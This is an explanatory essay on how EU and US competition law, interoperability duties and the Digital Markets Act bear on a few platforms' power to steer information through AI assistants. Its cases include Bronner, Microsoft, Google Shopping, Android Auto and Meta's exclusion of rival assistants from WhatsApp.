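# Whether interoperability and competition law can limit the influence of a few AI platforms over information

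## What platform influence is and which laws address it

A small number of companies run the services through which most people find information: search engines, phone operating systems, web browsers, messaging apps, social feeds and, increasingly, AI assistants. An AI assistant is a general-purpose conversational service, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Meta AI, that answers questions and may carry out tasks for the user. Together these services make up an information infrastructure. Whoever runs a part of it decides how to rank results, which settings come switched on, how an answer reads and what it leaves out. Steering means shaping, by such decisions, what users see, believe or choose. It need not be dishonest or even deliberate, since any list of results has a top. (In disputes over app stores the word has a narrower sense. "Anti-steering" rules there stop developers from directing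 customers to cheaper offers elsewhere.)

Legislators wrote competition law to keep markets open, not to keep information balanced. The question is whether it can still limit how platforms steer information, together with the European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets fixed duties in advance for the largest platforms.

### One question to a phone

Suppose the owner of an old house asks an Android phone's built-in assistant whether a heat pump is worth the money and who could install one.

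The maker of a phone's operating system shapes the replies users get by deciding which assistant responds. Google makes both Android and the Gemini assistant. In *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), the European Commission said that rival assistants have only restricted access to key Android functions, while Google's own AI services have full access. The operating system also controls what information an assistant can use, such as the phone's location or the app on the screen, and what actions it can take, such as opening a booking app and filling in the form.

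The assistant may then rely on what its model learned in training, or it may look things up. If it searches, the operator of the search index determines whether it finds, for example, a consumer group's test or a boiler manufacturer's blog. A page of search results would show ten links, but an assistant typically gives a few sentences. Its developer's choices in training affect whether running costs come before the purchase price, how confident the reply sounds and whether it mentions the subsidy. Users will rarely notice what the answer omits, because they have nothing to compare it with.

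The assistant may take the names of installers from the company's own maps service, or list installers that paid for placement. If it stores the conversation, it can use the details about the old house in its next answer, which makes a competitor that lacks those details a little less useful. Different companies can fill these roles, but on an Android phone Google can fill nearly all of them.

### Excluding rivals and steering users

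Exclusion means denying a rival a route to users, for example by keeping a competing assistant away from the voice command. Steering means wording answers to favour one option, such as gas boilers. The same companies often have both powers, so people confuse them, but a company can have one without the other. A monopolist could shut out every competitor without slanting its answers, while an assistant with 5% of the market could slant everything it tells its users.

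Competition law addresses exclusion directly but affects steering only indirectly. If rivals can enter the market, users who dislike one company's answers can switch, and the fear of losing them may deter the company from steering.

The two powers overlap in self-preferencing, a platform's better treatment of its own services than of rivals' services. *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports the European Commission's finding, announced in July 2026, that Google had favoured its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results. Google put them at the top of the search page or gave them richer visuals and filters, and did not give similar services from other companies the same prominence. This both steers users and harms competitors. But the breach lay in the unequal treatment of competing services, so a search engine that buried one side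 of an argument about pensions would not be self-preferencing if it had no product of its own at stake. The same article of the DMA also requires fair and non-discriminatory ranking conditions, which reaches somewhat further but is still more likely to benefit a business that objects to its ranking than a reader who saw only one side of an issue.

At least one European ruling has come closer to addressing the reader's interest. A footnote in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) cites a 2022 ruling by the EU's General Court on Google's Android contracts. The court held that Google's practices harmed consumers' interest in having more than one source of information on the internet, and it tied such interests to plurality in a democratic society. Plurality can therefore count as a reason to protect competition. However, the court was protecting the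 number of sources and took no position on what any of them tells people.

### Judging conduct afterwards

Under traditional competition law, an authority or a court decides whether a company's conduct was lawful after the company has acted. In the EU, the main provision on powerful single companies is Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows a company to hold a dominant position but forbids it to abuse that position. On 3 September 2026 the Commission, which enforces the article, withdrew its 2009 guidance and adopted its first Guidelines on how dominant companies unlawfully exclude rivals, as its *Application of Article 102 TFEU* (2026) records.

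The analysis has three steps: establishing whether the company is dominant in the relevant market, whether its conduct distorts effective competition and, if so, whether that conduct has an objective justification, such as efficiencies in which consumers share. A dominant company is one that can behave "to an appreciable extent independently" of its competitors, its customers and ultimately consumers. The European Commission treats a market share of 50% or more, held over a sustained period, as evidence of dominance in all but exceptional circumstances, and regards dominance as unlikely, though possible, below 40%. Two of its qualifications matter for AI, and they could support opposite sides in a case about a leading AI assistant. In fast-growing markets with short innovation cycles, a high share may be short-lived and therefore weaker evidence of dominance. But data that rivals cannot replicate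 may be a barrier to entry, which counts towards dominance.

Abuse can be exclusionary, when it hinders competitors, or exploitative, when it harms customers directly through unfair terms or excessive prices. A slanted answer looks more like exploitation, since the user bears the harm. But it is hard to classify as a price or a trading condition, and the new Guidelines cover only exclusion. Even for exclusion, the legal boundary is unclear. Abbott (2026), in *Competing Too Well*, objects that the Commission keeps considerable discretion to decide when vigorous competition becomes unlawful exclusion.

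American law is narrower. Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 (*Monopolizing trade a felony; penalty*, 2023) makes it an offence to "monopolize, or attempt to monopolize" any part of trade. Congress did not define "monopolize", as the U.S. Department of Justice noted in *Competition and Monopoly*, a 2008 report that it later withdrew, so the courts have defined it. According to the Federal Trade Commission's *Fact Sheets for Single Firm Conduct*, a company may have a monopoly and charge high prices, and it breaks the law only if it gains or keeps the monopoly by unreasonable methods. Section 2 therefore has no equivalent to the ban on exploitative abuse, and anyone who wants to use it against steering has to identify a rival that was excluded.

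Judging case by case lets an authority respond to practices that nobody foresaw, but it is slow. In 2018, before ChatGPT existed, the Commission fined Google over contracts that required phone manufacturers to pre-install Google Search and the Chrome browser if they wanted the Play Store. Google's final appeal failed on 2 July 2026, leaving a fine of €4.125 billion, according to the law firm Willkie (2026). Authorities can act sooner by using interim measures, which are temporary orders that apply during an investigation.

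### Setting duties in advance

The DMA reverses the order by setting out the duties first and requiring the company to show that it meets them. In its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), the European Commission argues that case-by-case enforcement would have cost more and taken significantly longer to achieve the same results, if it could have achieved them at all. The Commission is assessing its own work, though the Android case supports its point about time. The law's two main aims are contestability and fairness, neither of which concerns the balance of what users read. Contestability means that other companies can overcome barriers to entry and challenge a large platform on the merits of their products. Fairness means that the platform does not take a disproportionate advantage from the businesses that depend on it.

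The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) lists ten types of core platform services, including search engines, operating systems, browsers, messaging services and virtual assistants. The European Commission designates a company as a gatekeeper for particular services that businesses depend on to reach users, based mostly on the company's size and user numbers. By April 2026 it had designated seven companies (Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft) for 23 services, none of them a virtual assistant. A designated company has six months to comply. The Commission does not have to prove dominance or show that a particular practice harmed competition.

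Some of the duties come close to addressing steering. A gatekeeper must let users easily change default settings that "direct or steer" them to its own products, and must offer them a list of search engines, browsers or assistants at first use. The ban on self-preferencing applies to ranking even where the user gets a single result, so it can cover a spoken answer. Another article prohibits interface designs that subvert users' free choice, but only where the design undermines rights and choices that the DMA itself creates. That includes the choice to switch browsers but not how a user forms a view on heat pumps.

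Most enforcement consists of talks between the Commission, the gatekeeper and other interested companies. If a duty needs more detail, the Commission can adopt a specification decision, which sets binding measures without finding a breach or imposing a fine, though it can fine a gatekeeper that disobeys the decision. It adopted the first two specification decisions, both addressed to Apple, in March 2025. A non-compliance decision finds a breach and orders the gatekeeper to stop. The Commission can add a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for a repeat infringement, and periodic penalties if the company still does not comply. Three non-compliance decisions within eight years count as systematic non-compliance, which can lead to structural remedies or a temporary ban on acquisitions.

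So far the fines have stayed far below those ceilings. The European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) records fines of €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta, both in April 2025. In July 2026 Google became the third company to be fined, with €460 million for self-preferencing and €430 million for its app-store terms, according to Axios's *EU hits Google with $1 billion antitrust fine* (2026). Of the four fines, only the €460 million fine concerned how a company ranks what users see. The Google investigations also took twenty-eight months, although the law sets a target of twelve for such cases.

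Article 102 still applies alongside the DMA, and the Commission continues to use competition law to address new practices, including Meta's exclusion of rival AI assistants from WhatsApp.

### Four ways to open a platform

An order to "open up" a platform can require different things. One is vertical interoperability, which is a service's ability to work with the platform it runs on. Under the DMA, a gatekeeper must give outside providers effective access, free of charge, to the same features of its operating system or virtual assistant that its own services can use. It may take measures to protect the system's integrity if they are strictly necessary and proportionate and it can justify them. In the phone example, whether a rival assistant can respond to a voice command and book the installer depends on this duty.

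Horizontal interoperability links competing services, so that someone on one messaging app can write to someone on another. It addresses network effects, which keep people on an app because their friends are there, whatever they think of the app itself. The DMA imposes this duty only on messaging services, currently Meta's WhatsApp and Messenger. It phases the duty in, starting with text messages between two people and adding group chats after two years and calls after four.

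Data sharing gives companies access to a rival's data without connecting their products. Google must provide rival search engines, on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, with anonymised records of what people searched for, what the results page showed them and what they clicked. A smaller search engine can use those records to learn which results satisfy people, which it has too few users to discover alone. Data portability instead depends on a request from the user, who can transfer a personal record, such as a Google search history, to another company, continuously and in real time if they wish. This makes switching easier for that one person.

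The four affect who can provide answers, how good a newcomer's answers can be, and how much a user loses by leaving a platform, but not how an answer is worded.

### From a legal duty to less steering

For any of these measures to reduce steering, a chain of five links has to hold:

1. A law or an order obliges the platform to open something.
2. The access works in practice, technically and on terms that rivals can accept.
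3. Rivals use the access to enter the market.
4. Users adopt the newcomers, either in place of the incumbent or alongside it.
5. The incumbent's power to steer falls, and no other company simply inherits it.

Delays can arise early. Google has had to share search data since March 2024, but the European Commission judged in July 2026 that several features of its offer had made the sharing ineffective, and sharing under the new decision begins only in January 2027. Few competitors may enter, too. According to the Commission, two messaging services, BirdyChat and Haiket, announced that they would connect to WhatsApp twenty months after Meta's duty to open it took effect. The Commission also cites alternative browsers' reports of a surge in use after phones began showing choice screens, but a surge from a small base can leave the incumbent's share roughly unchanged.

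The fifth link raises a different difficulty, because new companies in a market do not automatically change what the established ones tell people. Newcomers may have an effect even without winning many users, since a company that could lose its users has a reason to treat them well. This pressure works for prices, which customers can see, but less well for an answer whose slant the user cannot detect. It fails if users enjoy the slant, or if the newcomers lean the same way as the incumbent. Multi-homing, the use of several competing services side by side, partly addresses this problem because comparing two answers to the same question can reveal what each leaves out. A householder who asked two assistants about the heat pump might discover that one had not mentioned the subsidy.

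## When a company must share what it controls: from Microsoft to Android Auto

A user can compare two AI assistants only if both can run on their phone, but under competition law even a dominant company may normally choose whom it deals with and keep what it has built to itself. The main exception is the essential-facilities doctrine, under which a company that controls something its rivals cannot do without may have to let them use it. In 1992 the European Commission defined such a facility as one that competitors need in order to serve their customers at all, according to *The “Essential Facilities” Doctrine in EC Competition Law* (1999). EU lawyers call denying access a "refusal to supply".

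Companies with their own AI assistants control much of what a new assistant needs, such as a phone's voice command or access to a messaging app's users. Where the DMA does not apply, whether anyone can make these companies share depends largely on the case law on refusals of access.

### American courts: from St. Louis to Verizon

In Terminal Railroad (1912), the US Supreme Court ordered a group of railway companies to admit other railways on equal terms. The group controlled the bridges and terminals at St. Louis, and other railways could not cross the Mississippi there without using them. Lawyers later traced the essential-facilities doctrine to this case, although the companies had acted together, and courts are more willing to intervene against a group than against a single company that refuses to share its property.

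A federal appeals court set out the standard test for the doctrine in 1983. MCI, a long-distance telephone company, needed to connect its calls to AT&T's local networks, and AT&T had refused. The court required MCI to prove four things: that a monopolist controlled the facility, that a competitor could not practically or reasonably duplicate it, that the monopolist had denied the competitor its use, and that the monopolist could feasibly have provided it.

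Two years later the Supreme Court reached a similar result by different reasoning. One company owned three of the four ski areas at Aspen, and for years it had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It then cancelled the ticket. The smaller company became desperate enough to offer, in effect, to buy the larger one's tickets at the retail price, but the larger one refused. The Court upheld a verdict against the larger company because turning down full-price sales suggested that it was giving up income now to weaken its rival later.

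The retreat came with the US Supreme Court's decision in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), or *Trinko*. Verizon owned the local telephone network in New York, and the Telecommunications Act of 1996 required it to lease parts of that network to competitors. In late 1999, competitors complained that Verizon was not filling many of their customers' orders. Regulators made Verizon pay $3 million to the US Treasury and $10 million to the competitors. A law firm that bought its phone service from AT&T, one of those competitors, then sued Verizon under section 2 of the Sherman Act.

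All nine justices ruled against the law firm. Three did so only because they thought AT&T, not its customer, was the right party to sue. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the other six, argued that forced sharing may discourage both the monopolist and its rivals from investing. He said it also turns judges into "central planners" who have to fix prices and terms, and makes competitors negotiate with each other, which can lead to collusion.

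He also explained why Verizon's case differed from Aspen. Verizon had never chosen to deal with its competitors, so its reluctance was not evidence of its motives. The ski company had refused to sell to its rival even at the retail price, whereas Verizon was slow to share its network at a price that regulators had tied to cost. The ski company also already sold lift tickets to the public, while Verizon had not sold the pieces of its network to anyone until Congress required it to.

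The US Supreme Court said that it had never recognised the essential-facilities doctrine and saw no need to recognise or repudiate it. It added that the doctrine serves no purpose where a regulator can already compel access. A US plaintiff therefore gains nothing from the doctrine when a statute already requires sharing, and otherwise has to show that the case is close to Aspen, which the Court placed "at or near the outer boundary" of liability.

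Oddly, a platform that let rivals in and then shut them out is therefore at greater legal risk than one that always kept them out, because a court may compare it to the ski company. American judges can still order sharing as a remedy once a company has broken the law in some other way, as a federal court did with Google's search data.

### Television listings, newspapers and sales districts

The EU's highest court was more willing to force sharing in a 1995 case about information. Broadcasters in Ireland and the United Kingdom held copyright in their weekly programme listings and used it to stop a publisher, Magill, from printing one guide to all the channels. The Court found this an abuse because nobody could publish such a guide without the listings, there was potential demand for it among viewers, the broadcasters had no objective reason to refuse, and the refusal was likely to shut out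 all competition in television guides. Of the older sharing cases, this one is the closest to the concern with steering, since a single guide lets viewers see what every channel is showing at a given time.

Newspapers fared worse. The publisher of *Der Standard*, an Austrian daily with 3.6% of national circulation, wanted to pay for a place in the early-morning delivery rounds of Mediaprint, whose two papers had 46.8% of circulation and reached 71% of newspaper readers. Mediaprint ran the only nationwide home-delivery scheme. The Court of Justice of the European Communities, in *Oscar Bronner* (1998), held that a refusal of this kind is an abuse only if it meets all of these conditions:

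- The refusal is "likely to eliminate all competition" that the company asking for the service could offer as a publisher of daily newspapers.
- The owner of the scheme cannot objectively justify the refusal.
- The service is indispensable to that company's business, because no actual or potential substitute for it exists.

*Der Standard* failed to show that Mediaprint's delivery scheme was indispensable. The Court counted sales by post, in shops and at kiosks as alternatives, even if they were less advantageous. It was not enough for the paper to argue that it had too few subscribers to run its own delivery rounds. It had to show at least that a second delivery scheme would be unprofitable even for newspapers with a circulation comparable to Mediaprint's.

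That standard is hard on small companies because it measures what a rival as large as the incumbent could do. A new search engine would have to show that building its own index would be unprofitable even with about as many users as Google has. Showing that it has too few users to justify the investment would not be enough. The Court also treated home delivery like any other distribution service and did not consider whether readers might lose a source of news.

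Six years later, the European Court of Justice explained in *IMS Health* (2004) how the conditions apply to intellectual property. IMS sold figures on medicine sales in Germany, broken down into 1,860 districts, or "bricks". It had invited drug companies to help improve the map of these districts and had given it free to pharmacies and doctors, and the industry came to organise its own data around it. A competitor first offered figures for 2,201 districts, found that customers did not want them, and switched to a map much like IMS's. IMS sued to enforce its copyright.

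The Court held that refusing to license something indispensable is an abuse if the refusal prevents a new product for which there is potential consumer demand, has no objective justification, and excludes all competition on a secondary market. An applicant that intends essentially to duplicate the owner's product is not entitled to a licence. But the Court also told the German judges to consider the effort and cost to customers of switching to another map. Customers who have built their business around one supplier can therefore help to make its product indispensable, even if a competitor could easily design a substitute. A company that had adapted its software and working habits to a single AI service would be in a similar position.

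The case also shows how unreliable quick intervention can be. In July 2001 the Commission ordered IMS to license the map as an interim measure. The president of the EU's lower court suspended the order in October, and the Commission withdrew it in 2003, so the order never settled the matter.

### Microsoft's server protocols

The case against Microsoft is the best test of what happens after a company loses. In the late 1990s, most office computers ran Windows and relied on servers to store files, run printers and check passwords. Microsoft also sold servers, and it withheld parts of the protocols (the rules Windows machines use to exchange messages) from other server makers, so their servers worked less smoothly with Windows computers.

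In March 2004 the Commission fined Microsoft €497 million, partly for bundling its media player with Windows. It also gave the company 120 days to provide complete and accurate documentation of the protocols, so that competitors could write their own software to work with Microsoft's products. Microsoft did not have to hand over the Windows source code.

The EU's Court of First Instance upheld the order on the protocols in September 2007 and loosened the condition about new products. It was enough for the Commission to show that Microsoft's refusal limited technical development to the detriment of consumers, without identifying a particular product that Microsoft had blocked.

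Microsoft took far longer than 120 days to comply. In July 2006 the Commission imposed a further penalty of €280.5 million because the documentation was still incomplete. Microsoft had also asked for royalties that the Commission considered unreasonable. In October 2007 it finally agreed to provide the documentation for a single payment of €10,000, with a separate royalty, much lower than before, for anyone who also wanted its patents. In February 2008 the Commission imposed another penalty for the period of excessive pricing. This was €899 million, which the General Court later reduced to €860 million. The penalties for disobeying the order came to more than twice the original fine.

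One of the rivals was Samba, a free program that lets Linux servers share files and printers with Windows computers. Volunteers had written it largely by watching what Windows machines sent each other and guessing the rules. A percentage royalty made no sense for software that anyone may copy, so the flat fee mattered more to Samba than any of the fines. In December 2007 a non-profit foundation paid the €10,000 and passed the documentation to the developers. In 2012, almost nine years after the order, they released Samba 4, which could manage the user accounts of a whole Windows network and was a real alternative to a Microsoft product.

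That delay came almost entirely from arguments over whether thousands of pages of technical documentation were good enough and what they were worth, not from doubt about the legal principle. Settling such arguments is the kind of supervision that Scalia thought courts could not provide. Here a competition authority did it, with experts and the power to impose heavy fines, and still needed three and a half years to get usable terms.

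### Access on worse terms

After Bronner, dominant companies had a good reason to describe any complaint as a refusal to supply, because the complainant then had to prove indispensability. Google made this argument in its dispute over price-comparison services. It had shown its own shopping results in boxes with pictures at the top of the search page. Competing comparison sites could appear only as plain blue links, which Google's algorithms could push further down. The Commission found that users gave little attention to anything below the first three to five results, and it fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017.

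Google argued that the Commission should have applied the Bronner conditions because the case was about keeping competitors out of the boxes, a facility Google had built for itself. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2024), better known as Google Shopping. The boxes were part of the results page, where competitors already appeared. The complaint was about the conditions on which competitors appeared there, and about Google both promoting its own service and demoting theirs.

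The judges explained that indispensability matters less in such a case because the remedy is milder. Requiring a company to be fair to someone who already has access interferes less with its property and freedom of contract than requiring it to deal with a competitor for the first time.

Google's argument had some merit. Every company that keeps an asset for its own use treats itself better than its competitors, and whether that counts as discrimination or refusal of access depends on how the asset is defined. Google refused access if the asset is the box on the results page, but discriminated if the asset is the page itself. The Court treated the page as the asset, so self-preferencing did not have to meet the stricter test for refusals of access.

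The same question will come up with AI assistants. If an assistant recommends installers from several directories but always puts its owner's directory first, the case resembles Google Shopping. If it uses only its owner's directory and has never been open to others, the owner will argue that Bronner applies.

### A platform built for other companies

*Sentenza della Corte (Grande Sezione)* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in the Android Auto case, changed the rule for outright refusals too. Android Auto puts a phone's apps on a car's built-in screen. In May 2018 the Italian energy group Enel launched JuicePass, an app for finding and booking electric car chargers. Enel ran over 60% of Italy's public charging stations for electric cars. In September it asked Google to make the app work on Android Auto.

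Google refused. Developers need ready-made patterns, called templates, to adapt their apps, and Google had written them only for media and messaging. When Enel asked again in December, Google cited security and the need to ration its engineers' time. Google Maps, which could also search for charging stations, did run on the car screen. The Italian competition authority fined Google €102 million in 2021. By then, Google had published a trial version of a template for charging apps.

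JuicePass would have struggled to meet the old Bronner conditions, since drivers could use it on their phones. According to *Android Auto (C-233/23)* (Castillo de la Torre, 2025), a talk that a director in the Commission's legal service gave in a personal capacity, the authority had nevertheless tried to fit the facts into those conditions. It had argued that drivers had no alternative that was convenient and safe at the wheel, which would have stretched the meaning of "indispensable" considerably.

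The Court instead considered why the indispensability condition exists, which is to protect a company's incentive to invest in infrastructure for its own business. If a company builds something with a view to other companies using it, an order to admit one more does not fundamentally change the business model behind the investment, so the condition does not apply. Judges can tell which kind of platform they are dealing with by checking whether the owner has already given third parties access, as Google had.

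The authority must still prove harm by showing that the refusal could exclude, obstruct or delay a product that competes, at least potentially, with something the dominant company offers or could offer. Google pointed out that Enel and other makers of charging apps had stayed in business and even grown. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted this as possible evidence that the refusal was harmless, but not as proof, because competition might have grown faster without the refusal. The authority does not have to define precisely the market in which the harm occurs, and that market may be only potential. This helps authorities in AI cases, because AI products change faster than their markets can be defined.

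A dominant company can justify refusing interoperability if a template for that category of app would endanger the integrity of the platform or the security of its use, or if some other technical reason makes interoperability impossible. If the only obstacle is that no template exists, the company must develop one. It may take a reasonable time, depending on the technical difficulty, the staff available and any regulatory constraints. It may also charge a fair and proportionate price that covers the actual cost and leaves an appropriate profit. Failure to answer a request may suggest that the company has no good reason to refuse. The company must support its justification with evidence, and the authority must then rebut that justification.

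Clifford Chance's *EU's Highest Court in Android Auto* (2025) explains that a dominant platform may have to create a connection that does not yet exist. Google objected to this. In a statement carried by Newswav's *European judges rap Google over access denied to auto app*, the company said that the feature was relevant to 0.04% of cars in Italy when Enel first asked for it, and that it preferred to follow user demand over the requests of particular companies. Italy's highest administrative court later upheld the authority's decision, as the legal news service Conventus Law reports. Almost six and a half years passed between Enel's first request and the judgment in Luxembourg.

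### Does forced sharing discourage investment?

Scalia's worries and those of the European judges overlap. Put together, they make an argument against nearly any duty to share:

1. Companies build expensive infrastructure because they expect to profit from having it when their rivals do not.
2. If a court may later make them share it, they will expect less profit and build less.
3. Rivals that can borrow the infrastructure have less reason to build their own.
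4. Whoever orders the sharing has to set a price and terms and then enforce them, and courts do this badly.

So sharing would help competition for a few years and harm it afterwards. Both courts relied on economic reasoning for the effect on investment, and neither cited a measurement of its size.

The usual reply to the point about profits is that the owner gets paid, but a fair access fee does not compensate for losing the advantage of having something that others lack. This holds even if the fee includes a profit, as it may under Android Auto. The Court's own reply is better, though incomplete. Google certainly expected other companies to use Android Auto, but that does not mean it expected to host competitors of Google Maps. A company may be willing to open its platform precisely because it can choose whom to admit. After the judgment, a cautious company might build its next platform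 for itself alone and keep the protection of Bronner. However, a platform without other companies' apps is usually a poor product, so a phone maker that shut out every outside developer to avoid a legal duty would probably lose more than it would by complying.

Letting rivals borrow a company's system can stop them from building their own only if they could have built one. Bronner orders sharing only where rivals could not build a substitute, so no one abandons a viable project. Android Auto drops that safeguard. This hardly matters in Enel's case, since a charging company was never going to develop its own system for car screens, but it could matter a great deal for a product that several well-funded companies are already trying to duplicate.

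The complaint about courts has the most evidence behind it, from the three and a half years in the Microsoft case. But it is an argument about who should supervise sharing, and Scalia himself praised New York's regulators for dealing with Verizon quickly. Europe took that approach in the DMA, which puts a standing regulator in charge. Supervision is still difficult, as Google's two years of ineffective search-data sharing show. The DMA also strengthens the investors' complaint, because it requires gatekeepers to open their operating systems free of charge, whereas the Android Auto ruling would let them charge a fee.

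The objection seems strongest for things companies are still spending heavily to create, such as the most capable AI models. It is weak for features like a phone's wake word or permission to read the screen. Google would build those for its own assistant anyway, and letting a second assistant use them does little to reduce its incentive to do so.

### An AI lab cuts off a customer

A harder example tests the difference between the two European rules. Suppose an AI lab sells other companies access to its language model, and a start-up has built a programming assistant on it. The lab then launches its own programming assistant and tells the start-up that its access will end in a week.

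Article 102 applies only if the lab is dominant. If the start-up can buy a comparable model from several other developers, the lab probably isn't dominant, and it may drop a customer for any reason, including a wish to avoid competition. Most such complaints would currently fail for this reason. But suppose the lab's model is so far ahead at programming that it has held well over half the market for several years.

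Under Bronner, the start-up would still very likely lose. Other models exist, and the Court counts alternatives even if they are less advantageous. Showing that the start-up cannot afford to train a model would not help, because the question is whether a company of the lab's size could. The start-up's best argument, drawn from IMS Health, would be that its customers may have built their work around how this model behaves, so switching to another would take exceptional effort. But that argument gets weaker the easier it is to switch models.

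Android Auto reverses the likely outcome. The lab did not build its model only for its own use, because it offered the model to outside developers, including the start-up. The start-up therefore no longer has to prove that the model is indispensable. The authority would need to show that access makes the app more attractive and that the cut-off could obstruct a competitor of the lab's new product. Both seem easy to show here. It is less certain that a model is a "digital platform" in the Court's sense, since a program that calls on a model is not quite an app running on a car screen. But the Court's reasoning concerns infrastructure generally and applies just as well to a model that a company rents out.

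The dispute would then depend on why the lab cut off the start-up. The lab might say the start-up was collecting the model's answers to train a competing model. This is a serious commercial grievance but not obviously a threat to the service's integrity or security, and banning that use might be enough to deal with it. Or the lab might say it had run short of computing power. The judges treated scarce resources as a reason for taking longer to build a connection, not for refusing one, although a dominant company may always try to show that its conduct was objectively necessary. An authority would want to know whether the lab had also cut off customers that did not compete with it.

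In the United States, the same facts would be closer to Aspen than to Trinko, since the lab had chosen to deal with the start-up and still sold the same access to others. The lab could defend itself by showing that it gave up no income, for instance because it sold the freed capacity to another customer at the same price.

Even a complete victory for the start-up would do little about steering. Its app would be back on the market, but the answers would still come from the lab's model, with any slant and omissions from the lab's training. Hardly anyone would mind this in a programming tool, but if the start-up ran an assistant for news or health questions, users would have two apps to choose from and get much the same answers from both. A rival that has its own model and lacks only a way to reach users can offer them different answers. The assistants that Meta shut out of WhatsApp included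 such rivals.

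## WhatsApp and rival AI assistants

Until January 2026, people could message ChatGPT in an ordinary WhatsApp chat without installing anything. OpenAI had connected it to the WhatsApp Business interface, which airlines and shops use to exchange messages with their customers. Microsoft's Copilot, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke were also available on WhatsApp. By October 2025, more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT this way, according to OpenAI's *Continuing your ChatGPT experience beyond WhatsApp* (2025).

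In March 2025 WhatsApp's owner, Meta, built its own assistant, Meta AI, into the app in Europe. In July the Italian competition authority began investigating whether Meta was imposing the assistant on users who had not asked for it. In October Meta announced that it would no longer allow rival assistants on WhatsApp.

### The October terms and Italy's order

The ban was a new clause in WhatsApp's business terms, dated 15 October 2025. It barred AI companies from using the interface to offer AI as the "primary (rather than incidental or ancillary) functionality", and let Meta decide "in its sole discretion" when that was the case. An airline could keep a chatbot that rebooks flights, because the chatbot is incidental to the airline's business, but an AI company could not offer a general-purpose assistant. The ban applied to newcomers immediately and to companies already on WhatsApp from 15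 January 2026, but it did not affect Meta AI.

The Italian Competition Authority acted first, extending its investigation to WhatsApp's new terms on 25 November 2025 and ordering Meta to suspend them on 24 December (*A576*, 2025). Meta called the order "fundamentally flawed" (Reuters, *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots*, 2025).

In its November decision, the authority explained how a short period of exclusivity could do lasting damage. WhatsApp had more than 37 million users in Italy, over half the population. If Meta AI is the only assistant on WhatsApp, users will get used to it and have less reason to look for another. Their conversations also give Meta training data that no competitor can collect. As Meta AI learns more about each person, it can tailor its answers, which makes switching less attractive. A ruling against Meta years later could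 restore rivals' access to WhatsApp, but it could hardly undo users' habits or the training Meta had already done with their data.

This was a prediction, and the authority cited no figures on how many people stay with the first assistant they try. The prediction is plausible, though, and it links excluding rivals to steering users more closely than most competition cases do, because people who settle on one assistant have nothing to compare its answers with.

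The authority had also considered stopping Meta from making its own assistant more prominent. Meta had recently added an "Ask" button to WhatsApp's search bar and an option to send a message to Meta AI when forwarding it. But the order announced in December covered only the business terms, so Meta AI kept its place in the app.

### The Commission's case

The News International's *EU orders Meta to allow free WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the European Commission opened its own investigation in December 2025 after complaints from the French start-up Agentik, a Spanish competitor and the Interaction Company of California, which makes Poke. The Commission used Article 102 because the DMA does not clearly cover the problem. The DMA's duty to open features applies only to operating systems and virtual assistants, and the Commission has designated WhatsApp as neither.

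On 9 February 2026 the European Commission sent Meta a statement of objections, which sets out its formal charges, and said that it might impose interim measures. Meta's ban on rival AI assistants in WhatsApp had by then been in force in most of Europe for more than three weeks. The Commission's *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures* (2026) left out Italy, where the national authority had already acted.

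Meta responded on 4 March by letting the assistants back in for a fee. The offer was for one year and only in Europe, according to Roya News' *Changes to "WhatsApp" for one year in Europe* (2026). In April the Commission issued supplementary charges, arguing that the fee had the same effect as the ban. In May Meta offered one free month, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*, but the Commission was not satisfied.

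On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore access within five working days, on the terms that had applied before 15 October 2025. The order lasts until the Commission reaches a final decision or until June 2029, whichever comes first. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

### Three findings

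The EU's antitrust procedure regulation allows interim measures if a company appears to have broken competition law and waiting risks serious and irreparable harm to competition. Because this was an abuse case, the European Commission had to find dominance, abuse and a risk of such harm. It had to establish dominance and abuse only "at first sight", a lower standard than in a final decision. The Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) sets out all three findings.

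The Commission found that Meta had been dominant in apps for personal communication across the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) since at least January 2023. It did not also need to show that Meta was strong in AI assistants, because a company can abuse its power in one market to gain ground in another.

Meta's apparent abuse was refusing access to infrastructure that it had developed for other companies and previously opened to them. That wording follows the Android Auto judgment, under which the Commission does not have to prove that access is indispensable. *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*, a blog post from the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer, had already argued that the judgment covered WhatsApp's business interface because Meta plainly built it for outside companies. Before October 2025, Meta's terms placed no limit on general-purpose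 assistants, and several were using the interface. That would weaken any defence that Meta built it for shops and airlines, not for competitors of Meta AI.

The Commission argued that the case was urgent because small companies and newcomers could still challenge large ones in this market, but Meta's policy might end that chance before the investigation finished. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner in charge of competition, warned that the market could have "tipped", meaning that one company could have pulled too far ahead for the others to realistically catch up. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026), she said that slow action by competition authorities might have let this happen in earlier technology markets.

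The finding of urgency seems the most open to challenge. ChatGPT's search feature alone averaged about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to 30 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, even though ChatGPT was missing from WhatsApp for more than half of that time. A market with a competitor of that size is not about to tip to Meta. The Commission's concern makes more sense for Luzia or Poke, which could run out of money long before a final decision. If the small developers disappeared, users could choose only among the assistants of a few very large companies.

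### Necessity and technical strain

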